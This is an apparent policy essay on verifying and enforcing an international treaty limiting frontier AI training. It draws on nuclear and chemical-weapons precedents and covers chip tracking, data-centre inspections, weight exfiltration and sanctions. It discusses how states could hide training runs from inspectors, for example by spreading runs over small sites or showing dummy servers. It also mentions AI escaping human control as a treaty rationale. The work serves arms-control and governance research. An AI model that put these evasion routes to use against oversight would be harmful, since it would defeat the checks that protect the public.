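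Inspectors can easily account for nuclear material at most power stations by counting the bundles of fuel. Accounting for it is much harder at a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel. If such a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and the measurements are off by 1 percent, the error is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs.

Accounting also reveals nothing about a site that a government has kept secret. In the 1980s Iraq did some of its nuclear weapons work at Tuwaitha, a complex that IAEA inspectors visited regularly, but the inspectors saw only the buildings Iraq had declared. The discovery of this programme after the Gulf War led to the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors visit more places at short notice, though they still need to know where to look. Whistleblowers exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme, as Wasil (2024) recounts in *Do We Want an “IAEA for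 AI”?*, and the inspectors went in afterwards.

The United States and the Soviet Union began with even less access. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), their first limits on long-range missiles, in the early 1970s, were verified by satellites and spying because the Soviet Union objected to inspections. A 1987 treaty on shorter-range missiles brought in inspectors, including a permanent American team at the gates of a Soviet missile factory.

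Under New START, which took effect in 2011, the United States and Russia could each conduct up to 18 inspections a year. The inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads, but the host could cover the warheads to hide their design. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the strongest nuclear inspection systems had no known major failures, although few governments had seriously tried to cheat them. Weaker systems had repeatedly missed secret nuclear facilities.

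The covers on the warheads are probably the most useful part of this history for AI, because they let inspectors check the number of warheads without learning how the weapons worked. AI inspectors would need a way to check how a company had trained a model without getting a copy of it.

### How far chips resemble uranium

AI chips, which are scarce and countable, could take the place of nuclear material in such a system. Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of monitoring large-scale training would be no worse than problems that nuclear inspectors had already managed. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, which is surely more sensitive than the location of a data centre. Baker roughly calculated that AI inspections would cost about the same as nuclear ones or less.

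Preparing would mean developing ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and setting up a limited inspection system that governments could expand later. Baker notes that every strong nuclear system grew out of a weaker one. The BWC never had inspectors, so its members had no inspection system to expand.

Chips are less like uranium in what an inspector can measure. Fuel for a typical nuclear power station contains up to about 5 percent of the type of uranium that bombs need, while a weapon usually needs about 90 percent, so a sample shows how close a country is to a weapon. A chip keeps no such trace of the work it has done. Physics also fixes how much plutonium a bomb needs, whereas the computation needed for a given level of AI keeps falling, and a trained AI model, unlike plutonium, can be copied. A register of chips could therefore show where forbidden training might happen, but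 inspectors would need other evidence to show whether it had.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose several independent layers of evidence, because a government that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. If inspectors are 99 percent likely to catch a forbidden job in a known data centre but only 20 percent likely to find a secret one, the cheat will build a secret one. The main methods differ a great deal in readiness and in how much they expose:

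| Method | What it can detect | Readiness | Secrets it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register and tracking | Chips that disappear after they leave the factory | Parts could start within about a year | Owners and locations |
| Satellites and power records | Large unreported data centres | In use, down to about 10 megawatts | Little beyond locations and power use |
| Inspections | Missing, extra or fake chips, and hidden rooms | Possible now, but labour-intensive | Equipment and layout |
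| Checks of declared work | False reports about how a company used its chips | Mostly designs and early research | Models, data and methods, unless the checks hide them |
| Security features on chips | Forbidden jobs, as they run | Basic versions exist, but hackers can probably defeat them | Little if they work, a great deal if they fail |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything that staff know about | Possible now, with unknown reliability | Whatever staff reveal |

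### Finding the chips

A register would list every advanced AI chip with its serial number, owner and location. New chips would be the easiest to register because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of them, and only three companies make the fast memory they need. Inspectors could count the chips as they left the factory. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect such counts to be enough to track new GPUs, the kind of chip that does most AI work. If tracking failed, governments could stop production at the few factories involved.

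Chips are harder to follow after the first sale, because they often pass through distributors and small resellers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes several checks that the United States could introduce within about a year. In one, an official could pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to an American embassy. An owner who had smuggled the chips abroad would struggle to get them back in time.

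A cheaper way to check a chip's location is to have a server at a known place send it a coded message and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within 5 milliseconds can't be more than about 750 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the software and at most $12.5 million a year to run the servers. The method reveals almost nothing about what the chip is doing. But it doesn't work while a chip is in a crate, and somebody who took control of a server could fake the result. In March 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill that would require exported chips to have some form of location check.

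These are American tools for enforcing American export rules. China would be very unlikely to agree to send its chips to an American embassy, so a treaty would need a depot and servers that both countries trusted. An international body could reasonably run them.

A register would start out incomplete because millions of chips are already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Governments could probably trace many of the others, but roughly a million might remain unaccounted for.

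To see how much that matters, take a training run of 10²⁶ operations that lasts 100 days. Suppose each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the surrounding equipment:

1. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so the run needs about 1.16 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.
2. Dividing by 4 × 10¹⁴ gives about 29,000 chips.
3. At 1.4 kilowatts each, those chips need about 40 megawatts.

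A million missing chips would be enough for 34 of these runs at once. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and one of the largest data centres, had 946 megawatts of power for its computers. One run would use about 4 percent of that.

Anyone doing the same run at a secret site would have to hide a 40-megawatt building. Satellite pictures would probably reveal it, mainly because of its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a 10-megawatt data centre can fit in a 2,000-square-metre building but usually needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are rare on buildings that small. In one test, software searching satellite pictures for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

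A developer could get close to that limit by spreading the run over a year, which would reduce it to about 7,900 chips and 11 megawatts. Electricity records might still reveal the site, since a data centre uses power steadily day and night, while most offices use much less at night. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories also use power steadily, and inspectors could get the records only if the government or the power company handed them over, which a government hiding its own project would not do.

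Deliberate concealment makes all of this less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 chips would be difficult to hide, but they can't rule it out. Their figure of 10 megawatts comes from a single analysis of public information, so intelligence agencies may well do better.

### Checking a known data centre

The easiest place to hide a 40-megawatt run may be inside a much larger, known data centre. Satellite pictures would not help, but inspectors could go in, compare serial numbers with the register and look for unreported rooms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates such inspections as possible now, but notes that they need a lot of staff and can't provide continuous monitoring.

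Inspectors who count chips can be deceived. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server company Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, as Avellar and Grunewald describe it, the smugglers showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers while the real ones were already in China. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors should therefore check people's identities and make sure the machines run. Video inspections would be cheaper, but software can now fake live video, so inspectors would need to make requests that staff could not have prepared for, such as opening a particular rack.

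Inspectors don't have to check every chip. Suppose 1 percent of declared chips are breaking the rules, and inspectors examine 300 at random. Each check has a 99 percent chance of finding a chip that complies, so the probability of finding at least one violation is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95, or 95 percent

This works almost equally well for a hundred thousand chips or ten million, so random checks take a large inspectorate very little effort. If all the chips at Colossus 2 were similar, the example run would occupy about 4 percent of them, and about 70 checks would give the same 95 percent chance of detection.

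The calculation depends on the checks being reliable. If inspectors recognise a forbidden job only half the time, 300 checks give a 78 percent chance of finding one. The calculation also covers only the chips that governments have declared, so inspectors would never sample an undeclared one, however many chips they checked.

Recognising a forbidden job is the difficult part. Dean and Larsen propose an accounting scheme in which a company would publish a report on its chip use, perhaps every two weeks, and outside auditors would verify it. The report would describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classified as harmless. But the company supplies the logs, so auditors need some evidence that it can't fabricate.

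One option is for inspectors to repeat part of a model's training. During training, a company regularly saves copies of the unfinished model. Inspectors could choose two consecutive copies, rerun the training between them on computers they trusted, and check whether the result matched the second copy. Small differences between machines can complicate the comparison, and Baker and colleagues warn that a company might invent a record that passes the test without having done the training.

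Even a perfect match would show only that the reported job took place. To check whether the chips had also done something else, inspectors could compare their electricity use with what the reported jobs should have used. These measurements are not precise enough yet. Even the 6 percent error that Dean and Larsen hope for would amount to 57 megawatts at a site the size of Colossus 2, so the whole 40-megawatt run could go undetected. The IAEA has the same problem at large plutonium plants.

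Inspectors could also monitor the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that would compute hashes of all the data passing through. Hashes are short codes that change if anyone alters the data. The inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the company would keep the data. Later, the inspectors could pick some hashes and require the company to put the matching data into a secure computer, which would check it and report only the result.

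This is the equivalent of the covers on Russian and American warheads. The company could also monitor the line to the inspectors through an optical splitter to make sure that only hashes were leaving. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding a false one. But the device exists only as a design, though they estimate that a few engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. It would not detect a forbidden run in progress, but it would make it harder to get the finished model out of the building without a record.

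Chips could in principle do more of this checking themselves. Many already have secure boot, a feature meant to stop them from running unapproved basic software. The approved software could keep a signed record of every job. Another feature, Confidential Computing, could let inspectors test a company's model without seeing the model or revealing their test questions to the company. The UK AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology group.

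These features give the clearest view of what a chip is doing, but a government would be unwise to rely on them for its security. According to Baker and colleagues, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of this technology in 2024. Manufacturers often can't fix a hardware flaw after selling the chip, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The United States and China would also have to trust reports from each other's chips. Separate devices that both governments had examined seem more promising, though they would take longer to install.

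Secrets will need protection even when a company invites inspectors in. Anthropic has said it plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to what its own risk teams have. When the company redacted METR's assessment, the evaluators still had the right to tell readers when a finding depended on missing evidence. An international inspectorate would report to governments that want their own companies to catch up, so it would probably have to keep most of its evidence confidential and publish only its conclusions.

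### The people who know

Engineers could report violations that technical checks might all miss. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, not including Microsoft staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Many others build the data centres and supply the parts. A treaty could give these people regular private meetings with inspectors and reward true reports. Inspectors could be limited to a set list of questions, so that workers could reveal a violation without giving away the company's methods.

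Governments could start this quickly because it needs no new technology, but it is hard to know how well it would work. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people and still stayed mostly secret for years. A state that threatened its engineers with prison could probably keep an AI project secret for years, especially if it chose a small, loyal team. The team could also get smaller as AI does more of the research.

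Intelligence agencies would fill some of the gaps, as they do for the IAEA, but most countries would then depend on other countries' intelligence. Baker and colleagues suggest that a third country could trust the United States to catch China cheating, and China to catch the United States, since each would want to. That seems reasonable while the two are rivals, but it would not help if they agreed to ignore each other's violations. A smaller country that suspected such an agreement would want an international inspectorate that collected its own evidence.

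### What would get through

Even if all these verification methods worked, they would mostly cover large numbers of chips in known places. Better training methods would still be a problem, because they are ideas and inspectors can't count them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that monitoring known chips can't prevent researchers from discovering better methods in a secret data centre and using them there. If methods improved sixfold in a year, a model as capable as the one in the 40-megawatt example would need less than 7 megawatts, which is below the size that satellites reliably find.

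backslashN noticed a related problem in a proposal called Plan A, which would allow developers to publish better methods on the assumption that inspectors were monitoring every cluster large enough to use them. That assumption looks much less safe if a frontier model takes fewer operations than outsiders thought.

A developer could also spread the training over many small sites. The 29,000 chips in the example would fit into 40 sites with about 725 chips and 1 megawatt each. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a data centre of this size can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket. Connections between sites are slower than those inside a building, so the developer would need training methods that exchange less data, but these are improving. Tracking the chips from the factory would still help, and so would whistleblowers, since neither depends on the size of the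 buildings.

Chips hidden before the treaty took effect would be harder to deal with, and they could keep working for a long time. In a study of more than a thousand Nvidia chips at an American research centre, staff replaced only about 0.45 percent a year, according to Avellar and Grunewald. However, newer chips would gradually make a hidden stock less competitive.

AI differs most from nuclear material in how easily it can be copied. A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training produces. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up one terabyte. It would fit on a pocket-sized drive, and a connection of 10 gigabits a second could transfer it in under 15 minutes. The recipient would not have to repeat the training.

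Running the copy would not require a large data centre. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, would let people keep the equivalent of up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored buildings. Each of these Nvidia chips has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 would have 1.28 terabytes, just enough to hold the model. They could serve only a few users at once, but that might be enough for a terrorist group, or for a government that wanted a particular weapon design.

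Inspectors can make a model harder to copy while it is still inside a monitored building. Suppose a data centre sends its customers a terabyte of answers a day, and a thief can hide stolen data in one-thousandth of it unnoticed. Stealing a one-terabyte model this way would take about 1,000 days. Developers could also encrypt the weights so that only approved chips could use them, which Baker and colleagues mention as a possible way to contain a model. Guards would still have to search people for drives at the door. None of these measures would help once even one readable copy had left the building.

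Developers cannot recall models they have already published. Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, and both took more computation to train than MIRI's draft would allow. Someone who trained one of these models further on sixteen chips of the kind in the example would exceed the draft's limit on further training, 10²³ operations, in about six months. That would break the treaty, but nobody would be monitoring those chips.

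A treaty could therefore do much more about the next generation of models than about the present one. Baker and colleagues accept that verification can't keep a given level of ability scarce forever, but they see it as a way to watch the most advanced models so that governments have time to prepare defences before a new ability spreads. If a new model could help people make pathogens, even two years' warning would give governments time to screen DNA orders and stockpile vaccines.

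### What researchers disagree about

The main disagreement is over whether human inspectors can make up for technology that isn't ready. MIRI's researchers believe their treaty would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments carried it out today. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips until better tools were available. Scher and Thiergart (2024) similarly argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many of the ideal tools are not feasible yet, but that data centre inspections can often replace them.

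Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They think states could eventually become confident that others are complying, but they expect that cheats could get around both the chip features and the attached devices until researchers make substantial progress. Koopmanschap and Barten are fairly confident about chips in monitored buildings but much less confident about hidden chips.

Some of this disagreement arises because people have different rules in mind. If a treaty requires a data centre to stop, inspectors can cut the power and check that it stays off without learning any secrets. If the treaty lets a company serve customers and do safety research but not train a more capable model, inspectors have to distinguish between similar jobs on the same chips. So the rules easiest to verify are also the ones companies and governments would like least. MIRI's claim is plausible for a near-total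 halt, but it would be much harder to defend for the licensing systems that most supporters of a UN treaty prefer.

Trials could settle much of this question. A government could set up unreported clusters of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 chips and ask an independent team to find them using satellite images, power records and sales documents. The team should also report its false alarms, because under a treaty each one would mean searching a place such as a hospital or warehouse. If the team regularly missed the 10,000-chip clusters, nobody could rely on a treaty without very strict chip tracking.

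A second trial could take place inside a working data centre. The company would secretly run a forbidden training job on 10, 4 or 1 percent of its chips, and auditors would try to detect it with power meters, repeated training and devices on the cables. A second team would try to use the auditors' equipment to steal a dummy model. If the auditors could reliably find the 4 percent job and the second team stole nothing, the case for a treaty that allows some training would be much stronger. If the auditors could find the job only by reading the company's code, governments would have to decide whether to accept that access.

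American and Chinese experts should run such trials together, since each side will doubt results that only the other has seen. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which has American and Chinese contributors, calls for research on verification that both countries can trust. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes trial audits of only the largest clusters, which would limit costs and the risk to trade secrets.

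A good precedent comes from the Cold War. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but for years the American government doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. In 1988 scientists from each country took their instruments to the other's test site and measured an explosion there. The two governments agreed on new inspection rules in June 1990, and the treaty took effect that December.

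## What happens when a state breaks the rules?

If inspectors caught a government training a forbidden model, they could not shut down the data centre themselves. Nuclear inspectors are in the same position. As Wasil and colleagues explain, the IAEA reports a violation to its members and the Security Council, which then decides whether to impose sanctions or use force. Both the IAEA and the OPCW can also suspend some of a member's rights. Syria, which Russia protected, and Russia itself have tested how effective the OPCW's powers are.

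### Syria joins under threat of attack

On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. They killed hundreds of people, or more than 1,400 by the American government's count. Syria had not joined the CWC. The United States prepared to bomb the forces of the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, until his ally Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead. Syria joined on 14 September under pressure from Moscow and Washington, to avoid air strikes, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

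Thirteen days later the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2118, which required Syria to destroy the weapons. If Syria did not comply, the Council would "impose measures under Chapter VII", according to extracts that Rappler published. Despite this wording, the Council would still have to vote on any particular measure, and Russia could veto it.

By late June 2014, ships had taken about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals out of Syria. An American ship neutralised the most dangerous ones at sea, and plants in several countries destroyed the rest. This was remarkable in the middle of a civil war. Bombing could not have achieved it, since bombs may scatter a nerve agent instead of destroying it. The removal required an American threat that Assad believed and a Russian government that preferred disarming its ally to seeing it attacked. But as Al-Bab (2025) points out, the OPCW had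 certified only the destruction of what Syria had declared.

### Three vetoes and a way round them

Syrian helicopters began dropping cylinders of chlorine on towns in the spring of 2014, before the last of Syria's declared chemicals had left the country. In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, set up a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW to identify who was responsible for such attacks. The investigators blamed Assad's forces for several of them and the Islamic State group for others. In February 2017 Britain, France and the United States proposed the kind of sanctions the Council had promised in Resolution 2118, including a ban on selling helicopters to Syria, but Russia and China vetoed them.

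That April, sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. The joint investigation was due to report on the attack in late October. Two days before it did, Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate, although 11 of the Council's 15 members voted in favour, according to the United Nations. The investigators blamed Syria anyway. Russia vetoed another renewal on 16 November and a Japanese proposal for a 30-day extension the next day. The last of these was Russia's eleventh veto on Syria, according to the Oman Observer's *Russia again vetoes bid to renew Syria chemical attacks probe* (2017).

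According to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*, Russia rejected the findings and wanted substantial reforms before the work continued. Some of its criticism was reasonable, since the investigators had never visited Khan Shaykhun. But the United Nations reports that the Japanese draft would have asked for proposals on the investigation's structure and methods within 20 days. If Russia mainly wanted better methods, it could have accepted that draft.

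Russia's opponents then took the matter to the OPCW, where nobody has a veto. In June 2018 a special conference of its members voted by 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify the culprits itself. Russia objected that only the Security Council could do this. The team the OPCW set up had to find "reasonable grounds" for its conclusions, the usual standard for international fact-finding, which is lower than a criminal court's. By January 2026 the team had investigated seven attacks, according to an OPCW progress report from March 2026. It blamed Assad's forces for six and Islamic State for one.

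In its first report, in April 2020, the team found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks on Latamenah in March 2017. The OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the sites behind the attacks, declare all its remaining chemical weapons and answer every open question about its original declaration. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 OPCW members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend some of Syria's rights. Russia, China and Iran voted against, according to Asharq Al-Awsat.

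The OPCW's punishment of Syria was unprecedented but mild. Syria could no longer vote, stand for the Executive Council or hold office in the organisation (OPCW, 2025). It had hardly been using these rights to protect itself, because Russia's veto in the UN Security Council gave it far more protection. Assad stayed in power for another three and a half years after that.

### What Assad had kept

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government began opening sites to inspectors. Assad had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW now suspects that more than 100 others may have played a part in the programme, according to its *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). By May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 of them and found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, as well as buried barrels of chemical warfare agents. Seventy-five undeclared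 cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army was investigating.

In August inspectors confirmed that Syria had destroyed 42 of the bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that this was the first such work in the country since 2014.

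The OPCW had known for years that Syria's declaration was wrong. Its staff had listed 26 unresolved issues since 2014, and 19 were still open in May 2026. Under Assad, they lacked a government willing to give honest answers. An AI inspectorate could likewise report for years that a country's chip register didn't match its purchases without ever finding the chips.

Syria got its vote back on 9 July 2026 in a consensus decision sponsored by 67 countries, according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights*. The original terms required it to complete all the 2020 measures first. In May it had not completed any, but the members had already agreed to let the Executive Council take partial progress into account. This was sensible, because the new government was cooperating and had not ordered the attacks. But the suspension had not visibly changed Assad's behaviour, and inspectors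 got in only as a result of a civil war.

### When the suspect is Russia

The OPCW had even less leverage over Russia. In March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia collapsed in Salisbury after somebody put a Novichok nerve agent on his front door. The OPCW took its own samples at Britain's request and confirmed that Britain had identified the poison correctly, but it did not say who had made or used it. Britain charged three Russian intelligence officers, but Russia will not extradite them. In December 2025 a British public inquiry concluded that Vladimir Putin must have authorised the operation. Russia denies involvement.

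In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight over Siberia. At Germany's request, the OPCW analysed his blood and urine and found another nerve agent of the Novichok type. Even the treaty's newly extended lists did not include this variant, although the general ban covered it. In October 2021, 45 countries used the convention's consultation procedure to ask Russia for an explanation. Russia replied with questions of its own. None of the 45 then requested a challenge inspection.

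The OPCW was also a target of espionage. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian intelligence officers next to its headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. An AI inspectorate would hold secrets worth far more money than the OPCW's, so it should expect many similar attempts.

Russia has suffered politically, losing its seat on the Executive Council in 2023 and failing to win one every year since. In the vote of November 2026, Poland received 117 votes, Estonia 111 and Russia 46, according to Ukraine's foreign ministry. Russia therefore has no vote when the Council considers whether to stop a challenge inspection. But it is still a member of the OPCW and can vote at the annual conference, and losing an election does not oblige it to hand over a suspect or open a laboratory.

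In Syria, the OPCW established the facts and named the culprit despite a great power's objection, but it could not make a state under that power's protection comply. In the Russian cases, it identified the type of poison used and left the accusation to others. It might go further in a future case, because since June 2018 a member investigating an attack on its own territory has been able to ask the OPCW for help in identifying the attackers. Compelling Russia to act on the findings would be as hard as before.

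### Slower than a training run

A state that breaks an AI treaty gets most of its reward when training ends, because it can then copy the model and hide the copies. In the example of a 40-megawatt run, that takes 100 days. Responses to chemical attacks took between three days and more than nine years:

| Violation | Response | Days between them |
|---|---|---|
| Khan Shaykhun, April 2017 | American missile strike on a Syrian airbase | 3 |
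| Ghouta, August 2013 | Security Council adopts Resolution 2118 | 37 |
| Salisbury, March 2018 | OPCW confirms the poison | 39 |
| Navalny, August 2020 | European Union sanctions on six Russian officials and an institute | 56 |
| Khan Shaykhun, April 2017 | Joint investigation blames Syria | 205 |
| Latamenah, March 2017 | OPCW blames the Syrian air force | 1,111 |
| Latamenah, March 2017 | Syria loses its vote | 1,489 |
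| Kafr Zeita, October 2016 | OPCW blames the Syrian air force | 3,399 |

The four fastest responses would all have come before the model finished training. In each case, one or more governments could act without Russia's consent, Russia agreed, or the OPCW only had to identify a chemical. Nearly fifteen such training runs could have been completed back to back before Syria lost its vote.

An AI inspectorate should be able to work faster than the OPCW did in Syria. The OPCW had no attribution team until 2018, and it was investigating a war zone. Once the team took up the attack on Kafr Zeita, it still needed 21 months. Computer logs and an intact data centre would be easier to examine than an old bomb crater, if the host let inspectors see them.

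Suppose that another government becomes suspicious a month into the run, and that everyone then moves as fast as the CWC's rules and the Council's best performance on Syria allow:

1. On day 30 the government requests a challenge inspection.
2. On day 35 the inspectors get inside.
3. By day 39 they have finished.
4. By day 69 they have delivered their final report.
5. On day 106 the Security Council adopts a resolution, 37 days later, as it did after Ghouta.

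The model would have been ready on day 100. This is also an optimistic schedule, because it assumes that no permanent member objects.

The treaty could save most of this time by acting on preliminary findings. CWC inspectors must submit theirs within 72 hours of returning from a challenge inspection, which would be about day 42. If an AI treaty required the host to switch off the suspect chips at that point, while the investigation continued, the run would still be 58 days from completion. Some halts would be mistakes, and the treaty should probably compensate the owners, since idle chips are expensive. If a host refused, other governments would have good reason to suspect a violation, and they would have 58 days to prepare.

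### Remedies against the two leaders

The response would depend largely on who had broken the rules. If a company cheated without its government's knowledge, the government could cut the power and arrest the managers the same day, so the treaty should require every member to have a law that allows this. If the offender were a country other than the United States or China, those two might both want to stop it, and the Security Council could act.

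Even when the great powers agree, the UN can be slow to act. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear sites in August 2002, but the UN didn't impose its first sanctions until December 2006, with Russia and China voting in favour.

Because the United States and China can each veto sanctions against themselves, any remedy against either would have to work without the Security Council.

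MIRI's draft treaty would stop countries outside it from buying advanced chips. Members could also cut off a country that cheated, but the chips already in its data centres would keep working for years. Any training run in progress would finish, and the embargo would mainly prevent larger ones later. The United States has restricted sales of the best chips to China since October 2022, yet in 2025 MIRI's researchers still estimated that the nearest Chinese company was only months behind.

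An embargo against the United States would be harder still. Taiwan makes the chips, but it depends on American weapons for its defence and would be very unlikely to join. China could separately put pressure on the United States by restricting exports of rare-earth metals, which many American manufacturers need. When it did so in 2025, the United States negotiated. But manufacturers keep stocks, and a shortage of the magnets made from these metals would not shut down a data centre.

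Governments can cut off access to their customers much faster than they can agree on a UN resolution. On 31 March 2023 the Italian data protection authority, acting without the UN, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy, changed its privacy notices and controls, and restored the service four weeks later, on 28 April.

OpenAI could satisfy Italy without giving up much, though. A company that expected to have AGI in 58 days would give up far more by stopping, and might accept losing a few markets for a while. A military project has no customers to lose. A ban would also hurt the importing countries, whose hospitals and ministries may by then rely on the service. Market bans are more promising as a standing condition of sale, under which a developer loses access whenever it refuses an inspection, than as a punishment that governments must organise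 during a crisis.

The United States and China would not worry much if an AI agency suspended their voting rights as a sanction. They might care more about losing confidential warnings about incidents or access to other members' data centres, so the treaty should give members benefits worth keeping.

An AGI treaty could make penalties start automatically. Under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, if a participant complained of a serious breach, the earlier UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing the continued suspension, and the others could not block this. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September although Russia and China objected.

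An AI treaty could use the same kind of automatic penalty to restrict chip exports or market access, and the 30-day period is much shorter than a 100-day training run. The penalty would not need a vote, but governments and companies would still have to carry it out. Russia and China, for example, have refused to recognise the restored sanctions on Iran.

The American missile strike three days after the Khan Shaykhun attack was the fastest response to any of Syria's chemical attacks, but the attacks continued. The OPCW's team later found that Syrian forces had dropped chlorine on Saraqib in February 2018 and on Douma that April. The United States bombed Syria again after the Douma attack, this time with Britain and France.

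A threat to bomb a data centre in the United States or China is hard to believe because carrying it out would risk nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would start with something less drastic, such as a cyberattack that quietly ruins a training run, and that the fear of sabotage could deter states from racing for dominance. Sabotage is probably the only remedy that could stop a training run partway through without the host's cooperation, but it is also the easiest to misuse. A government might wreck a harmless project because of faulty intelligence, or pretend to suspect a violation in order to damage a competitor, and the victim would have good reason to retaliate.

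Military force is also too late if the state has already moved what the attack was meant to destroy. After American and Israeli aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA could no longer account for more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. A terabyte of model weights is much easier to move than that uranium.

If the other broke the rules, the United States or China could retaliate in kind by resuming training, without needing anyone's permission. Arms treaties between two equals have usually relied on this kind of retaliation. When Russia stopped cooperating with inspections under New START, the treaty's joint commission could decide nothing without Russian consent. The United States responded in 2023 by withdrawing Russian inspectors' visas, but both countries said they would stay within the limits on warheads.

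The threat of resumed training would deter cheating better if the other side could detect violations early. If China discovered an American run on day 42 and had its own chips ready, it could finish a similar model 42 days after the Americans. If it learned of the run only when the model appeared, it would be at least 100 days behind. A six-week lead would rarely be worth losing the treaty, but a lead of more than three months might be, especially if the new model could speed up AI research enough to widen it. Between these two countries, faster detection would probably prevent more cheating than heavier penalties.

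But if the treaty existed because such models might escape human control, a second model would add to the danger. The CWC forbids members to answer a gas attack with gas, and an AI treaty might need a similar rule. A government that had just watched its rival cheat would find such a rule hard to accept. One compromise would let the injured state prepare its chips immediately but start training only if the other side had not stopped training within, say, two weeks. That would give the violator a reason to stop while its model was still unfinished.

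## Will the leading states and companies accept limits?

Inspections and penalties only matter if the United States and China join a treaty. A common reason to doubt that they will, given in the summary of Irakli Beridze's interview, is that everybody wants advanced AI, whereas in the end nobody wanted chemical weapons.

The superpowers could do without chemical weapons, but some governments, including the United States, still wanted them. In December 1987, while diplomats in Geneva were negotiating the ban, the United States resumed making nerve gas shells after an eighteen-year pause. The following year, the director of the CIA said that about 20 countries might be developing chemical weapons. Syria secretly kept some of its chemical weapons for a decade after promising to destroy them all.

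Nearly everyone wants AI. Moses Jeres of Zambia's UN mission calls access to computing the main constraint for most African countries, according to China Daily (2026), and his government would hardly welcome a treaty that made chips scarcer. Nearly everyone wanted chemicals too, and the CWC left them to industry while banning chemical weapons. No government wants an AI system that it can't control, but the same training can produce both the useful system and the dangerous one, so limits on dangerous systems also deprive governments of useful ones.

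Governments sometimes accept limits on things they all want. They agree on fishing quotas, for example, because uncontrolled fishing could leave no fish for anyone. Whether they would do the same for AI depends on how dangerous they think the race is and whether they expect their rivals to comply.

### A game with two states

A simple game shows how these two things interact. The numbers are invented and only illustrate the logic. Two equally advanced states each choose whether to hold back or race towards AGI. If both hold back, each gets 60. If one races alone, it gets 100 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 50. Any race, by one state or both, also carries a probability *p* of a catastrophe that leaves both with −100 instead. A state's average result is then:

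| | *p* = 0 | *p* = 10% | *p* = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| It races alone | 100 | 80 | 40 |
| The other state races alone | 0 | −10 | −30 |
| Both race | 50 | 35 | 5 |

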